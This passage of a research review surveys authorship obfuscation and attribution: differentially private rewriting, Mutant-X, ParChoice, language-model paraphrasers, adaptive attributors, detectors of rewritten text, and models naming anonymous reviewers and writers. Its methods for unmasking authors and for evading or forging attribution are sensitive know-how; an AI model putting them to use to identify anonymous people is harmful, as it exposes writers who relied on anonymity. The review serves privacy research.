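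DP-Prompt, the version that Khan and colleagues tested, gets its randomness from the way a language model picks words. The model gives every possible next word w a score u(w). The program clips the scores to a range of width Δ, then picks a word with probability proportional to e^(u(w)/T), where T is the temperature. Changing the input can alter e^(u(w)/T) by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). The probability is this value divided by its sum over all words, which can also change by at most that factor, so ε = 2Δ/T for each word. A small ε therefore requires a high temperature, which makes unsuitable words almost as likely as suitable ones. The ε values also add up, so a hundred words at ε = 25 each give the whole text a much weaker guarantee of ε = 2,500.

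Even if 25 were the budget for an entire text, an output could still be up to e^25, or about 72 billion, times more likely to come from one text than from another, so the privacy guarantee would rule out almost nothing. If rewriting at ε = 25 hides an author, it does so through the noise itself, not the guarantee, and the evidence is again a test against a particular attributor.

At a small ε the guarantee is strong, but it applies to meaning as well as style. The texts x and x′ could be "Approve the loan" and "Refuse the loan", and at ε = 1 nobody could identify the original from the output with more than 73% accuracy. A rewriter with that guarantee cannot deliver messages reliably, however good its language model is. *Author Obfuscation Using Generalised Differential Privacy* (2018) uses a more flexible version, where the permitted ratio grows with the distance between the two texts. If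 the distance measures meaning, the rewriter must make paraphrases hard to tell apart but may leave contradictory texts distinguishable. The quality of the guarantee then depends on how well the distance measures meaning.

### A comparison from 2026

Khan and colleagues tested several of these methods on 15,070 blog posts by ten authors, using a fixed attributor. They report the attributor's performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of each author's texts it finds with how often it is right when it names that author.

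They judge damage in three ways. For embedding similarity, a model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists shows how alike the texts are, with 1 for identical texts. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, here GPT-2: a perplexity of 41 means that each word was on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 41 options. It says nothing about whether the text is true to the original. Finally, because embedding similarity can stay high when a text loses its names and technical terms, they compare word frequencies:

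D = Σ IDF(t) P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

P(t) and Q(t) are the frequencies of word t in the original and rewritten text, and IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. A high D suggests lost information, though replacing a word with a faithful synonym also raises it.

The table gives their main results for the blog posts. The surviving shares are approximate because they are calculated by treating F1 as accuracy and assuming that guessing scores 10.

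| Method | Attribution F1 | Surviving share | Embedding similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 66.45 | 100% | 1 | 41 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 100 | 58.10 | 85% | 0.812 | 928 |
| Plain paraphrasing, older baseline | 53.10 | 76% | 0.787 | 837 |
| Plain paraphrasing, Llama 3.2 | 36.61 | 47% | 0.752 | 56 |
| ALISON | 29.53 | 35% | 0.704 | 368 |
| Style-guided rewriting, Llama 3.2 | 26.02 | 28% | 0.702 | 42 |
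| Differential privacy, ε = 25 | 7.13 | below 0 | 0.589 | 8,770 |

Strict differential privacy at ε = 25 hides the authors completely but sacrifices readability. At ε = 100, most of the authorship signal returns, and the text is still far less fluent than the original. Measured by embedding similarity, ALISON preserves about as much meaning as style-guided rewriting, but its text is much less fluent, probably because it replaces phrases inside existing sentences.

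The figure of 53.10 for plain paraphrasing understates how well a paraphraser can work. It comes from a baseline that earlier researchers designed for comparison with differential privacy, and its perplexity of 837 indicates poor text. When Khan and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters, for an ordinary paraphrase, F1 fell to 36.61 and the text stayed fluent. The surviving share is 76% for the baseline and 47% for Llama 3.2, although both rows describe plain paraphrasing.

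Adding the style profile lowered F1 by another ten points, but it also lost some meaning. The unguided version has higher embedding similarity (0.752 against 0.702) and loses less information by the word-frequency measure (41.11 against 48.75). Khan and colleagues say that unguided paraphrasing loses the most utility, but their figures support this only for fluency. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the guidance. With the same method but another small model, MiniCPM3, F1 was 49.46 and embedding similarity was 0.820, so that model had changed the text less.

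One blog post shows changes in meaning that the numbers don't measure. The blogger mentions an article on human stupidity, continues an earlier discussion and asks readers for blog designs and colour schemes. In the published excerpts, differential privacy at ε = 100 and a plain paraphrasing baseline both reduce the post to the same sentence about looking for new designs. Khan and colleagues mark the blogger as hidden in one case and identified in the other, which is hard to explain unless the full outputs differed. The style-guided version keeps the post's structure but begins "I recently came across an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns", which removes the reference to stupidity and the blogger's opinion.

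When the comparison was repeated on 3,959 short Google reviews by nine people, style-guided rewriting lowered the attributor's F1 from 76.78 to 20.76. A profile that described only length lowered it slightly further, to 19.32. An attributor retrained on the rewritten reviews reached an F1 of 35, higher than the fixed one.

### When removing more must cost more meaning

Within a single method, removing more of the author's signal usually loses more meaning. The older paraphrasing baseline has a setting that controls how far it strays from its most likely wording. As Khan and colleagues let it stray further, F1 on the blog posts fell from 53.10 to 49.88 and then 46.83, while embedding similarity fell from 0.787 to 0.750 and then 0.710. The weight α in Mutant-X works similarly. Some newer rewriters build this trade-off into training. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation* describes one,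 KiP, which uses reinforcement learning to balance privacy, meaning and fluency.

The amount of meaning lost in removing a given amount of signal varies between methods. On the Google reviews, ALISON and Llama's plain paraphrase hid the authors about equally well, with F1 scores of 29.72 and 29.37, but embedding similarity was 0.606 for ALISON and 0.791 for the paraphrase. Strict differential privacy at ε = 25 had both a higher F1 and a lower similarity than style-guided rewriting, so it hid authors less well and preserved less meaning. Gröndahl and Asokan ran ParChoice first and used Mutant-X only on the documents that ParChoice had failed to hide. This combination equalled or beat the success rate of Mutant-X alone on all four test sets and raised the share of acceptable paraphrases from 32% to 53%.

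Part of the apparent loss of meaning also comes from the measures. Mahmood and colleagues treat a high METEOR score, which reflects word overlap, as evidence that meaning was preserved. Khan and colleagues treat a low score on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, as evidence of privacy. A perfect paraphrase in entirely new words would therefore score badly on meaning in the first study and well on privacy in the second. Any study that measures meaning by word overlap will find a trade-off even where the meaning has not changed.

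When the identifying signal is part of the meaning, as with the restaurant critic's complaints about bread, removing it inevitably removes some of the meaning. Khan and colleagues suspect that their attributor relied partly on content. When they told the model to write neutrally without giving it a profile, F1 on the blog posts fell a little further, to 24.10, and the text lost more of its informative words. Dropping a blogger's favourite subject also lowers F1, so a lower score could reflect a change in either content or style. Tone is harder to separate from content, since calling people stupid is both a habit of expression and an opinion. Differential privacy with a small ε also inevitably removes meaning, because its guarantee requires hiding every difference between texts.

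Disrupting the signals in a text's formatting can leave its meaning almost intact. Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, compared translation, paraphrasing, imitation by a language model, and the insertion of invisible characters, look-alike letters and alternative spellings. The insertions confused the attribution program most because it reads characters literally, but they barely affect a human reader and leave the author's wording in place. Dilworth acknowledges, however, that routine text cleaning can undo them, and the test used a single essay whose original was among the program's training texts.

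For most signals in the wording, then, any loss of meaning comes from the rewriter's limits. Mutant-X preserved the meaning of one sentence when it swapped "babies" for "infants", but mistakenly changed the meaning of another by replacing "fact" with "hunch". Khan and colleagues' rewriters had three to four billion parameters and were far weaker than the best current models, which would probably make fewer such mistakes. A stronger model may also stay closer to the original wording when it has no reason to change it, as MiniCPM3 did, which would leave more of the signal in place.

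## Testing against a reader that has seen rewritten text

Most of the figures so far for how much signal survives rewriting come from fixed, or "static", attributors, which are trained only on original text. An investigator with a copy of the rewriter can do better by running each candidate's known writing through it and training an adaptive attributor on the output. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024), a paper on differentially private rewriting, reports that recent studies all found the adaptive attributor stronger than the fixed one.

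Suppose Ann always writes "big", Ben always writes "large", and an attributor has learned this. A rewriter then changes "big" to "large" and "large" to "sizeable". The attributor assigns all of Ann's texts to Ben and cannot attribute Ben's. But an attributor trained on rewritten texts learns that "large" indicates Ann and "sizeable" indicates Ben, so it is right every time. The rewriter has only moved the signal to other words. To remove it, the rewriter would have to change both words to the same one.

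### The advantage of moving last

Let A(f, R) be the accuracy of attributor f on the output of rewriter R. A designer who has f can search for the R that makes this accuracy as low as possible, which is what Mutant-X does when it checks its changes against an attributor. A reader who has R can search for the f that makes it as high as possible. The two searches generally end at different values, because

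max_f min_R A(f, R) ≤ min_R max_f A(f, R)

On the left side, the reader commits to an attributor and the rewriter responds, while on the right side the rewriter commits first. The inequality always holds because, for any attributor f₀ and rewriter R₀, the lowest accuracy of f₀ across all rewriters is at most A(f₀, R₀), which is at most the highest accuracy any attributor can reach against R₀. With Ann and Ben, the gap is as wide as it can be, because the rewriter can defeat any fixed rule by swapping words, and the reader can defeat any swap with a new rule.

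In a test with a fixed attributor, the rewriter is the last to adapt. When someone is trying to stay anonymous in practice, the investigator usually adapts last, because a published text stays the same while investigators can return to it years later with better tools. Gröndahl and Asokan add that if an author can approximate the investigator's attributor well enough to tune a rewriter against it, the investigator can probably approximate the author's rewriter too.

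### Fifteen bloggers

Zhai and colleagues tested both orders on 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, using 80 for training and 20 for testing. Their attributor was a random forest of 50 decision trees that vote on the author, with the Writeprints-Static features. They used two rewriters. Mutant-X had tuned its changes against the same type of attributor, while DS-PAN, their name for the rule-based program by Castro and colleagues, uses no attributor.

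The table gives their accuracies, with the surviving share in brackets. Guessing would score 6.7%.

| Attributor trained on | Original posts | DS-PAN output | Mutant-X output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% (63%) | 44.3% (54%) |
| DS-PAN output | 57.3% | 68.6% (88%) | 57.3% (72%) |
| Mutant-X output | 72.0% | 48.5% (60%) | 75.7% (99%) |
| Output of both | 68.3% | 63.9% (82%) | 69.0% (89%) |
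| Output of both, and originals | 66.3% | 61.2% (78%) | 68.8% (89%) |

Mutant-X lowers the fixed attributor's accuracy above chance from 70.0 points to 37.6, or 54% of its original level. After training on Mutant-X's output, the attributor recovers to 69.0 points above chance, or 99% of the original level. In a test set of 300 posts, that is about 227 correct answers, compared with 230 before any rewriting.

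The Fano bound shows the same recovery in bits. Before rewriting, the attributor's guesses carry at least 2.24 bits about the author. On Mutant-X's output, they carry at least 0.80 bits if the attributor is fixed and 2.18 bits if it is adaptive. Both attributors worked from the same rewritten posts, so those posts must contain at least 2.18 bits about the author. Most of the signal had moved to places where the fixed attributor could not use it, so a researcher who had only that attributor might have concluded that Mutant-X destroyed nearly two thirds of the signal.

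Mutant-X hid authorship better than DS-PAN against the fixed attributor but worse against the adaptive one. Zhai and colleagues suggest that DS-PAN does better against the adaptive attributor because it makes more and larger changes. These changes also preserve less of the original meaning. DS-PAN's average METEOR score was 0.38, compared with 0.46 for Mutant-X. The phrases DS-PAN deleted may have contained the 12% of the signal that the attributor did not recover, or the attributor may have needed more than 80 posts per author to find it.

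The averages hide large differences between bloggers. On DS-PAN's output, the attributor identified one blogger every time, regardless of what it had trained on. Its accuracy on another rose from 45% to 80% when it had trained on DS-PAN's output, and its accuracy on a third never exceeded 35%.

### Guessing the wrong rewriter

An investigator may not know which program an author used to rewrite a text. An attributor trained on the output of both rewriters recovers much of the lost accuracy on each, but less than one trained only on the right rewriter. This may be partly because Zhai and colleagues kept the training set the same size, so the attributor trained on both saw half as many examples from each.

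Accuracy falls further when the attributor is trained on the wrong rewriter's output. An attributor trained on DS-PAN's output scores 57.3% on Mutant-X's, which is still 13 points better than the fixed attributor, which has never seen rewritten text. An attributor trained on Mutant-X's output scores 48.5% on DS-PAN's, slightly worse than the fixed attributor's 50.7%. Training on obfuscated documents helps on average over the two rewriters but not in this second case, although Zhai and colleagues conclude that it always tends to help.

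They also attribute 13 points of the recovery on Mutant-X's output to training on noisier text of any kind, and a further 18 to training on the output of the right program. Some of the 13 points could come from retraining itself, because any newly trained forest differs from the one the rewriter searched against and may recover some accuracy without learning anything about rewriting. In Gröndahl and Asokan's test, retraining on only the original texts had already undone most of Mutant-X's success. It also cut ParChoice's success rate from 47% to 20% when ParChoice could query the attributor.

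### Recognising a rewritten text

Training on rewritten text makes an attributor worse at identifying who wrote ordinary text. The attributor trained on DS-PAN's output loses 19 points on the original posts. Knowing whether a text has been rewritten therefore helps in choosing which attributor to use.

In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan trained detectors to distinguish rewritten documents from originals. They used the language models BERT and GPT-2 to estimate how likely each word was in its context. Programs that rewrite text often choose synonyms that are unlikely in context, so rewritten texts contain fewer highly likely words. Most of their best detectors sorted a document's word likelihoods from highest to lowest, plotted them as a curve, and used a classifier trained to tell the curves of rewritten documents from those of originals. The test documents came from authors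 who were not in the training data.

The best detectors reached an F1 score of 0.92 on rewritten academic prose and 0.77 on rewritten blog posts. On the rewritten texts that had fooled an attributor, the best scores were 0.95 and 0.83, perhaps because changes large enough to hide an author are also easier to notice. The average of these four scores, 0.87, is optimistic for an investigator who must choose a detector in advance, because the best detectors were selected from 160 designs by their scores on the test data. Half of the designs averaged 0.72 or less.

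Detection also depended heavily on the rewriter. The average error rate was 7% for DS-PAN, 48% for the averaging program by Karadzhov and colleagues, and 72% for Mutant-X. Mutant-X is therefore harder to detect than DS-PAN, although it is easier to undo. An investigator can also work without a detector. Zhai and colleagues trained an attributor on originals and both kinds of rewritten text, and it scored between 61% and 69% on all three, though this training lowered its score on the originals by ten points.

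Detectors that rely on unlikely words will probably work less well on paraphrases by language models, which tend to choose likely words. Khan and colleagues' style-guided rewrites were about as predictable to GPT-2 as the original blog posts. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, warn that heavily rewritten messages may also escape detectors designed for AI text.

### Rewriters for unknown attributors

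The designer of a rewriter can also prepare for an unfamiliar attributor. In *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) kept Mutant-X's search and replaced the attributor that guides it. They tested each version against eleven attributors, using groups of five authors.

When Mutant-X used a single support vector machine to guide its rewriting, it fooled that classifier on 93.7% of documents but fooled a random forest with the same features on only 1.6%. The two classifiers had the same features available but relied on different ones. The five most important for one part of the support vector machine were all function words, such as "by" and "and", while the random forest's top five included the frequencies of the letter "a" and the digit 1. Rewriting that removes the features one classifier relies on can therefore leave the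 other's almost intact.

Haroon and colleagues therefore used a guide made of ten small classifiers, each trained on 30 randomly chosen features, which decide by majority vote. To change the outcome, Mutant-X has to alter a wider range of features. Its average success rate was 38.0% with this guide, compared with 18.3% with a support vector machine and 21.7% with a random forest. Those averages include cases where the guide was also the judge. Without them, the rates are about 35%, 11% and 21%, so the new guide still does best, but Mutant-X fails about two times in three with it. The new guide also led to larger changes in the texts, with a METEOR score of 0.36, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the other two.

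These attributors were new to the rewriter, but they had trained only on original writing. Haroon and colleagues argue that choosing features at random would also hinder adversarial training, because an opponent can't predict the choice. They didn't test this experimentally, and an adaptive attributor can learn from the rewritten texts without knowing which features guided the search.

More recent rewriters transfer much better. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite one AI model's summaries to resemble another's. Their attributors correctly identified the source of unmodified summaries from four AI models 86% of the time. After rewriting, the attributors named the imitated model in 61% of cases and the true source in only about 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although the rewriter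 had never had access to them. Yuan and colleagues say they did not test attributors retrained on the rewrites, so the rewriting could have removed the signal or moved it, as Mutant-X did.

### Does random paraphrasing resist retraining?

ParChoice is as vulnerable to retraining as Mutant-X when it uses an attributor to choose paraphrases. In Gröndahl and Asokan's test with two bloggers, ParChoice cut attribution accuracy from 91% to 44%, but adding rewritten sentences to the training data raised it to 90%. With five bloggers, ParChoice cut average accuracy from 71% to 32%, and retraining raised it only to 63%.

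The exception was a version of ParChoice that picks its paraphrases at random. Retraining on its output lowered accuracy on the rewritten sentences from about 81% to 42%. Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that the wide variety of paraphrases makes each author's habits less prominent in the training data. That could explain why accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance for two authors, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell below 50%.

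The random version did not hide the authors. The 81% came from the fixed attributor, which an investigator can go back to if retraining makes the results worse. The text still held at least as much signal as the better of the two attributors could find. Gröndahl and Asokan recommend more randomness as a partial defence, but this experiment shows only that one attempt at adaptation failed.

### Tests with language models as rewriters

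Language models change more of each sentence than Mutant-X, DS-PAN and ParChoice do, so they might remove more of the signal. In *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to paraphrase IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews, with ten authors in each set. The attributor's F1 score on the original reviews was 0.99 for IMDb and 0.97 for Yelp. Paraphrasing lowered the score by 54% for IMDb and 73% for Yelp when the attributor was not retrained, but by only 10% and 24% when it was trained on paraphrases.

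The table compares these results with the earlier ones and with Khan and colleagues' results on Google reviews. The shares for the three sets of reviews are approximate because they use F1 in place of accuracy.

| Rewriter and text | Candidates | Share, fixed | Share, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant-X, blog posts (Zhai and colleagues) | 15 | 54% | 99% |
| DS-PAN, blog posts (Zhai and colleagues) | 15 | 63% | 88% |
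| ParChoice, blog sentences (Gröndahl and Asokan) | 5 | 24% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, IMDb reviews (Utpala and colleagues) | 10 | 40% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5, Yelp reviews (Utpala and colleagues) | 10 | 19% | 73% |
| Small language models, Google reviews (Khan and colleagues) | 9 | 15% | 36% |

The adaptive attributor recovers a lot in every row, but the amount that remains hidden varies. GPT-3.5's paraphrases hid little from it, probably in part because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the content. In one published example, GPT-3.5 dropped the reviewer's "Ouch" and "Boy can they throw down!" but kept the tuna appetizer, the lack of phone signal and the price of the club soda, so a reviewer who mentions prices in every review would remain recognisable.

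Khan and colleagues' result is the best evidence that a language model can remove a signal as well as change its form, because an attributor retrained on rewritten text still could not recover about two thirds of the signal. But the result comes from one attributor tested on a few thousand short reviews, and a better one might recover more.

Few other tests from 2025 and 2026 retrain an attributor on text that a language model has rewritten. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) uses both static and adaptive attackers, but its purpose is to compare ways of dividing a privacy budget in differentially private rewriting. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025), which covers identifying the language model that wrote a text, reports that Mutant-X lowered accuracy by 0.6% to 17%, depending on the model, and leaves adaptive defences to future work. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*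 (2026) adds paraphrased documents to the training data, but its detector measures how far AI was involved in a text, not who wrote it.

Malik and Awan had a small language model rewrite posts by 50 bloggers "for clarity and professionalism". The accuracy of LUAR, a neural attributor designed to recognise style, fell from 81.5% to 15.0%, a surviving share of 16%. On the same rewritten posts, the accuracy of a simpler attributor that counts words and character sequences fell from 81.0% to 42.5%, a share of 51%. The posts therefore held far more identifying information than LUAR's result suggests. Malik and Awan call the loss "erasure", but both attributors had trained only on original writing, so the results don't show how much of the lost signal was erased and how much survived in a form the attributors hadn't learned to recognise.

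### What adaptation requires

The adaptive attributor in these experiments has advantages that a real investigator may lack. Zhai and colleagues trained their attributor on 80 posts by each candidate, all processed by the same program as the test posts. They assumed that the true author was among the candidates, and they acknowledge that adversarial training will help less if new rewriters keep appearing that investigators cannot obtain. With DS-PAN, samples from the wrong program did not help. An author who rewrites with a private language model and unpublished instructions could leave an investigator with only such samples, though someone using a popular assistant with an ordinary request probably could not.

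A more lasting defence is to make different authors' texts alike, as when both "big" and "large" become the same word. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly does this for students' forum posts. One language model reduces a post to bullet points, and another turns it into a template with the academic content removed. A third uses these to write five new versions, each imitating posts from a different set of students with a similar style, and the program releases the version closest to a noisy average of their styles. Li and colleagues report a lower risk of attribution than for the original posts, even against a model built for attribution. The bullet points discard the student's phrasing, but the template deliberately keeps the connectives, which are among the function words that stylometry has relied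 on since the Federalist study.

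## Which marks of a human author survive rewriting

Attribution accuracy reflects the combined effect of all the cues in a text that point to its author, from a missing comma to a strong opinion. Rewriting affects some of these cues more than others. The table ranks six kinds of cue, from least to most durable, by how well they survive when a language model rewrites a text and tries to keep its meaning.

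| Cue | Example | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | A fondness for brackets | Usually disappears |
| Word choice | "Verdant" instead of "green" | Mostly disappears, except for names and technical terms |
| Function words and syntax | Hamilton's "upon" | Weakens, especially under heavy rewriting |
| Order of argument | The price first, then the food | Often stays |
| Subject matter | The economics of happiness | Stays, but rarely identifies anyone on its own |
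| References and opinions | A citation of one's own paper | Stays, and can identify the author on its own |

The ranking draws on experiments with different writers, texts and rewriters, so neighbouring rows could easily swap places. The marks are also ranked only by how well they survive rewriting, not by how much they help identify who wrote a text. A text's subject, for example, nearly always survives a faithful rewrite, but thousands of people may write about it.

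### Marks in the wording

Language models punctuate differently from people. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares scientific texts written by people with language models' paraphrases of them. The paraphrases contain fewer brackets and more commas, and they use longer words that people tend to learn later in life.

Changing how often people use a punctuation mark on average does not by itself hide who wrote a text. If Ann uses ten pairs of brackets per page and Ben uses four, and a model halves both numbers, a reader can still tell them apart. But punctuation is easy to change without affecting the meaning, and easy to fake. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife and then emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He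 had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because he used semicolons for a different grammatical function than she did.

Vocabulary also changes a great deal. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tracks 13 markers of style in personal narratives rewritten by language models, and the largest changes were in vocabulary and function words. Words specific to the subject are an exception, since a paraphraser can turn "verdant" into "green" but usually has to keep "chemotherapy". This may help explain the synonym-based attributor's success on translated texts.

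How well function words and syntax survive depends on how much the rewriter changes. They survived round-trip translation fairly well, but heavy rewriting by a language model damages them more. In one of Malik and Awan's collections, rewriting weakened the writers' style but left their topics in place. LUAR lost little accuracy because it could still identify writers by topic, but an attributor limited to function words lost a lot.

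Some authors' use of function words is less distinctive than others'. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained language models on only the function words from eight authors' works. The models learned author-specific patterns for five of the eight. Models trained on only the content words also learned some patterns specific to each author, though they distinguished authors less well than models trained on the full texts.

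### Naming authors after a rewrite

Desai and colleagues tested whether language models could still identify a text's author after it was rewritten. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon itself then tried to name the author of the original and of each rewrite from that text alone, with no candidate list, web access or writing samples.

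Most of the texts appeared online after Opus 5.5's release, so the model could not have memorised them. These were journal peer reviews, stories, research papers on language processing, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The researchers also used 398 private peer reviews by six people whose authorship was never public. They removed bylines and similar giveaways but left in citations.

The table gives the accuracy before rewriting and the average accuracy after the two rewrites. Guessing would almost never produce the right name, so the surviving share is the second figure divided by the first, with no correction for chance.

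| Texts | Opus 5.5 | Share | Argon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% → 15.6% | 38% | 40.7% → 14.9% | 37% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% → 10.4% | 62% | 10.0% → 6.9% | 69% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% → 14.8% | 71% | 23.5% → 15.2% | 65% |
| Stories | 20.1% → 16.3% | 81% | 18.6% → 15.8% | 85% |
| Research papers | 34.7% → 31.4% | 90% | 31.7% → 25.0% | 79% |

Well over half of the signal survived a strong model's attempt to remove it, except in the private reviews. The results for papers are based on few texts. Opus named an author of 41 papers before rewriting and 37 after (90%), so the difference from Argon's 79% may mean little.

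These shares probably understate what a determined reader could recover. Opus and Argon received the same prompt for rewritten texts as for originals, so the prompt did not prepare them for the rewriting. The test also left out Claude Fable 5.2, which named nearly twice as many of the Reddit commenters as Opus did from the original comments.

The private reviews lost almost two thirds of their signal, which is harder to explain because they are the same kind of text as the public ones. Opus rated all six reviewers as familiar, so the loss does not seem to come from the models having seen less about them. With so few writers, the result may reflect the habits of two or three of them. If Opus had identified those few mainly by their phrasing, rewriting would have hidden them well.

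### Why content lasts

A reader could name who wrote a paper just by knowing who works on its topic. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that a detector had classified as written by people. They gave Opus varying amounts of information about each paper and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher. An answer counted as correct if either person was among the paper's authors.

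Opus named an author of 12% of the papers when given five keywords describing the topic, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. A description of the particular problem and approach therefore reveals much more about who wrote a paper than its broad topic does.

The remaining 23 points are not a measure of style, because the full text adds methods, results and citations as well as sentences in the authors' own style. The abstract also contains some of the authors' phrasing along with their ideas. The questions differed too, since Opus had to say who worked on the problem when it saw keywords or an abstract, and who had written the paper when it saw the full text.

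The effect of subject matter is easier to measure in peer reviews. Opus named the reviewer in 2.0% of cases when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28.4% when given the review itself. The subject alone can therefore account for about 7% of its success. Since about 70% of the signal in public reviews survived rewriting, most of what survived must have come from something more specific in the review, either its content or wording that Argon failed to change.

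References are one likely source of the identifying signal. Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews cite the reviewer's own work, but Opus named the reviewer in 76% of those, compared with 11% of the rest. By this count, about a third of its correct answers on public reviews came from those 106. A paraphraser has to keep these citations to preserve the review's meaning.

Opinions and self-descriptions can also identify an author. Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* and listed three clues in its explanation: the reviewer claimed to be "primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and combined British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. A faithful paraphrase would keep the self-description and the opinion, but could easily remove the distinctive spelling and syntax.

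Such explanations may not reveal the real reason a model named a particular author, but they differ between right and wrong answers. In 5,000 reviews for a machine learning conference, Fable tended to be right when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier research, and wrong when it cited the standard format of a review.

Content can identify an author only if the reader already knows something about that person. To measure this knowledge, Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate how familiar it was from 0 to 3. Opus and Argon identified the writer in 1% to 4% of texts by people they had rated 0, and in 58% to 61% of texts by people they had rated 3. A model that has learned what someone works on and argues for can still match those facts to a text after every sentence has changed.

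Among the stories, the signal survived rewriting more often when Opus knew the author well. Of 34 stories by authors it rated as very familiar, Opus named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after, so 86% of the correct answers survived. For the other 165 stories, it gave about eight correct answers before and five after, or roughly 60%. Those numbers are small, and a model that knows an author well probably knows the author's style too. When Fable recognised a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited the combination of her fragmentary sentences and her subject matter. The results for familiar authors are therefore consistent with content surviving rewriting, but they cannot prove that content alone was responsible.

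Content also survives only if the rewriting is meant to preserve it. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) finds that rewriting with differential privacy removes details of place, time and personal interaction and suppresses many grammatical features, so this kind of rewriting can remove even the most durable cues in the ranking.

### Rewriting guided by the reader's reasons

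A rewriter can remove more of the signal if told which features identified the author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a program built around GPT-4.1 that identifies who wrote a news article. The program measures features such as word and sentence length, punctuation and tone, and compares them with a profile of each candidate's earlier articles. It then lists the features that led to its answer and turns them into instructions for rewriting the article, a method Zhang and Zhang call guided recomposition.

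They tested it in two settings. In the targeted setting, the agent has up to 500 earlier articles by one journalist and must decide whether that journalist wrote a new one. Half of the test articles are by the journalist, so flipping a coin would give an F1 score of about 0.5. In the open-world setting, the agent has no suspect. It searches a database for likely authors, ranks them, and succeeds if the true author is in its top three.

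| Rewriting | Targeted F1 | Share | Open-world success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 100% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 80% | 3.5% | 22% |
| Guided recomposition | 0.561 | 19% | 1.2% | 8% |

The shares for the targeted setting are approximate because they are calculated as if F1 were accuracy, but plain paraphrasing clearly left most of the signal in one setting and removed most of it in the other.

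One reason is that the targeted agent compares the article with only one person. Suppose it scores similarity out of 100 and names that person as the author if the score is above 60. If a paraphrase lowers the true author's score from 80 to 65, the agent still gives the right answer. In the open-world setting, four other journalists might score 70, and the same paraphrase would drop the true author from first place to fifth.

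The open-world agent also has to find the author before it can compare writing styles. With a shortlist of 20, its database search included the true author for 78% of unaltered articles. Picking three names at random from that list would succeed about 12% of the time (0.78 × 3/20). The agent's 15.6% was not much better. If the test used this default list, the 3.5% after paraphrasing is far worse than random picking. Paraphrasing must have either kept many authors off the shortlist or pushed them down the ranking, but we can't tell which from the overall success rates. The open-world result is therefore weaker evidence of how much style survived than the targeted result.

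Zhang and Zhang think that plain paraphrasing protects authors poorly because it often keeps sentence structure and high-level phrasing. Their results give this some support. The agent's F1 for a single target was 0.62 with only syntactic features, such as sentence length and the number of function words, and 0.73 with only vocabulary features, such as the proportion of words that appear once. A light paraphrase could leave many of these features nearly unchanged.

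Guided recomposition can also change how an article develops its argument and which themes it emphasises. The further fall from 0.762 to 0.561 is therefore consistent with the order of an argument surviving ordinary paraphrasing. But the method also changes vocabulary and sentence length, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of order.

Desai and colleagues provide some indirect support for where the ranking places order of argument. They asked models whether a document's ideas, including its organisation, came from a person or a machine. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or revised the prose, Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as human 99% of the time. But some of those documents had been only lightly edited, and their claims and events may have been stronger clues than their order. Order of argument still has the weakest evidence for its place in the ranking.

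Guided recomposition also has an advantage that a writer in hiding would lack, because the agent whose explanations guide the rewriting also judges the result. Mutant-X lost most of its success without that advantage. Zhang and Zhang also did not retrain their agent on rewritten articles, and they used only embedding similarity to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

### Imitating another writer

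A language model can try to add another person's marks to a text as well as remove the author's. Zeng and Nini tested whether this defeats authorship verification. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, samples of a target's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in the target's style. The targets were 76 people who wrote work emails, 46 who wrote text messages and a group of Twitter users.

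Six verification methods then scored the results using a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the target as the author and negative if it favours someone else. Most scores were negative. One neural method, AdHominem, was often inconclusive, but none of the six regularly attributed the imitations to the target. Prompts that had the model plan its imitation or vote on several drafts worked no better overall than a single sentence of instruction.

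Three of the methods used texts in which tags such as "noun" and "verb" replaced the content words. These methods could use only function words, punctuation and the pattern of the tags, so GPT-4o had failed to reproduce the target's grammar as well as their favourite topics.

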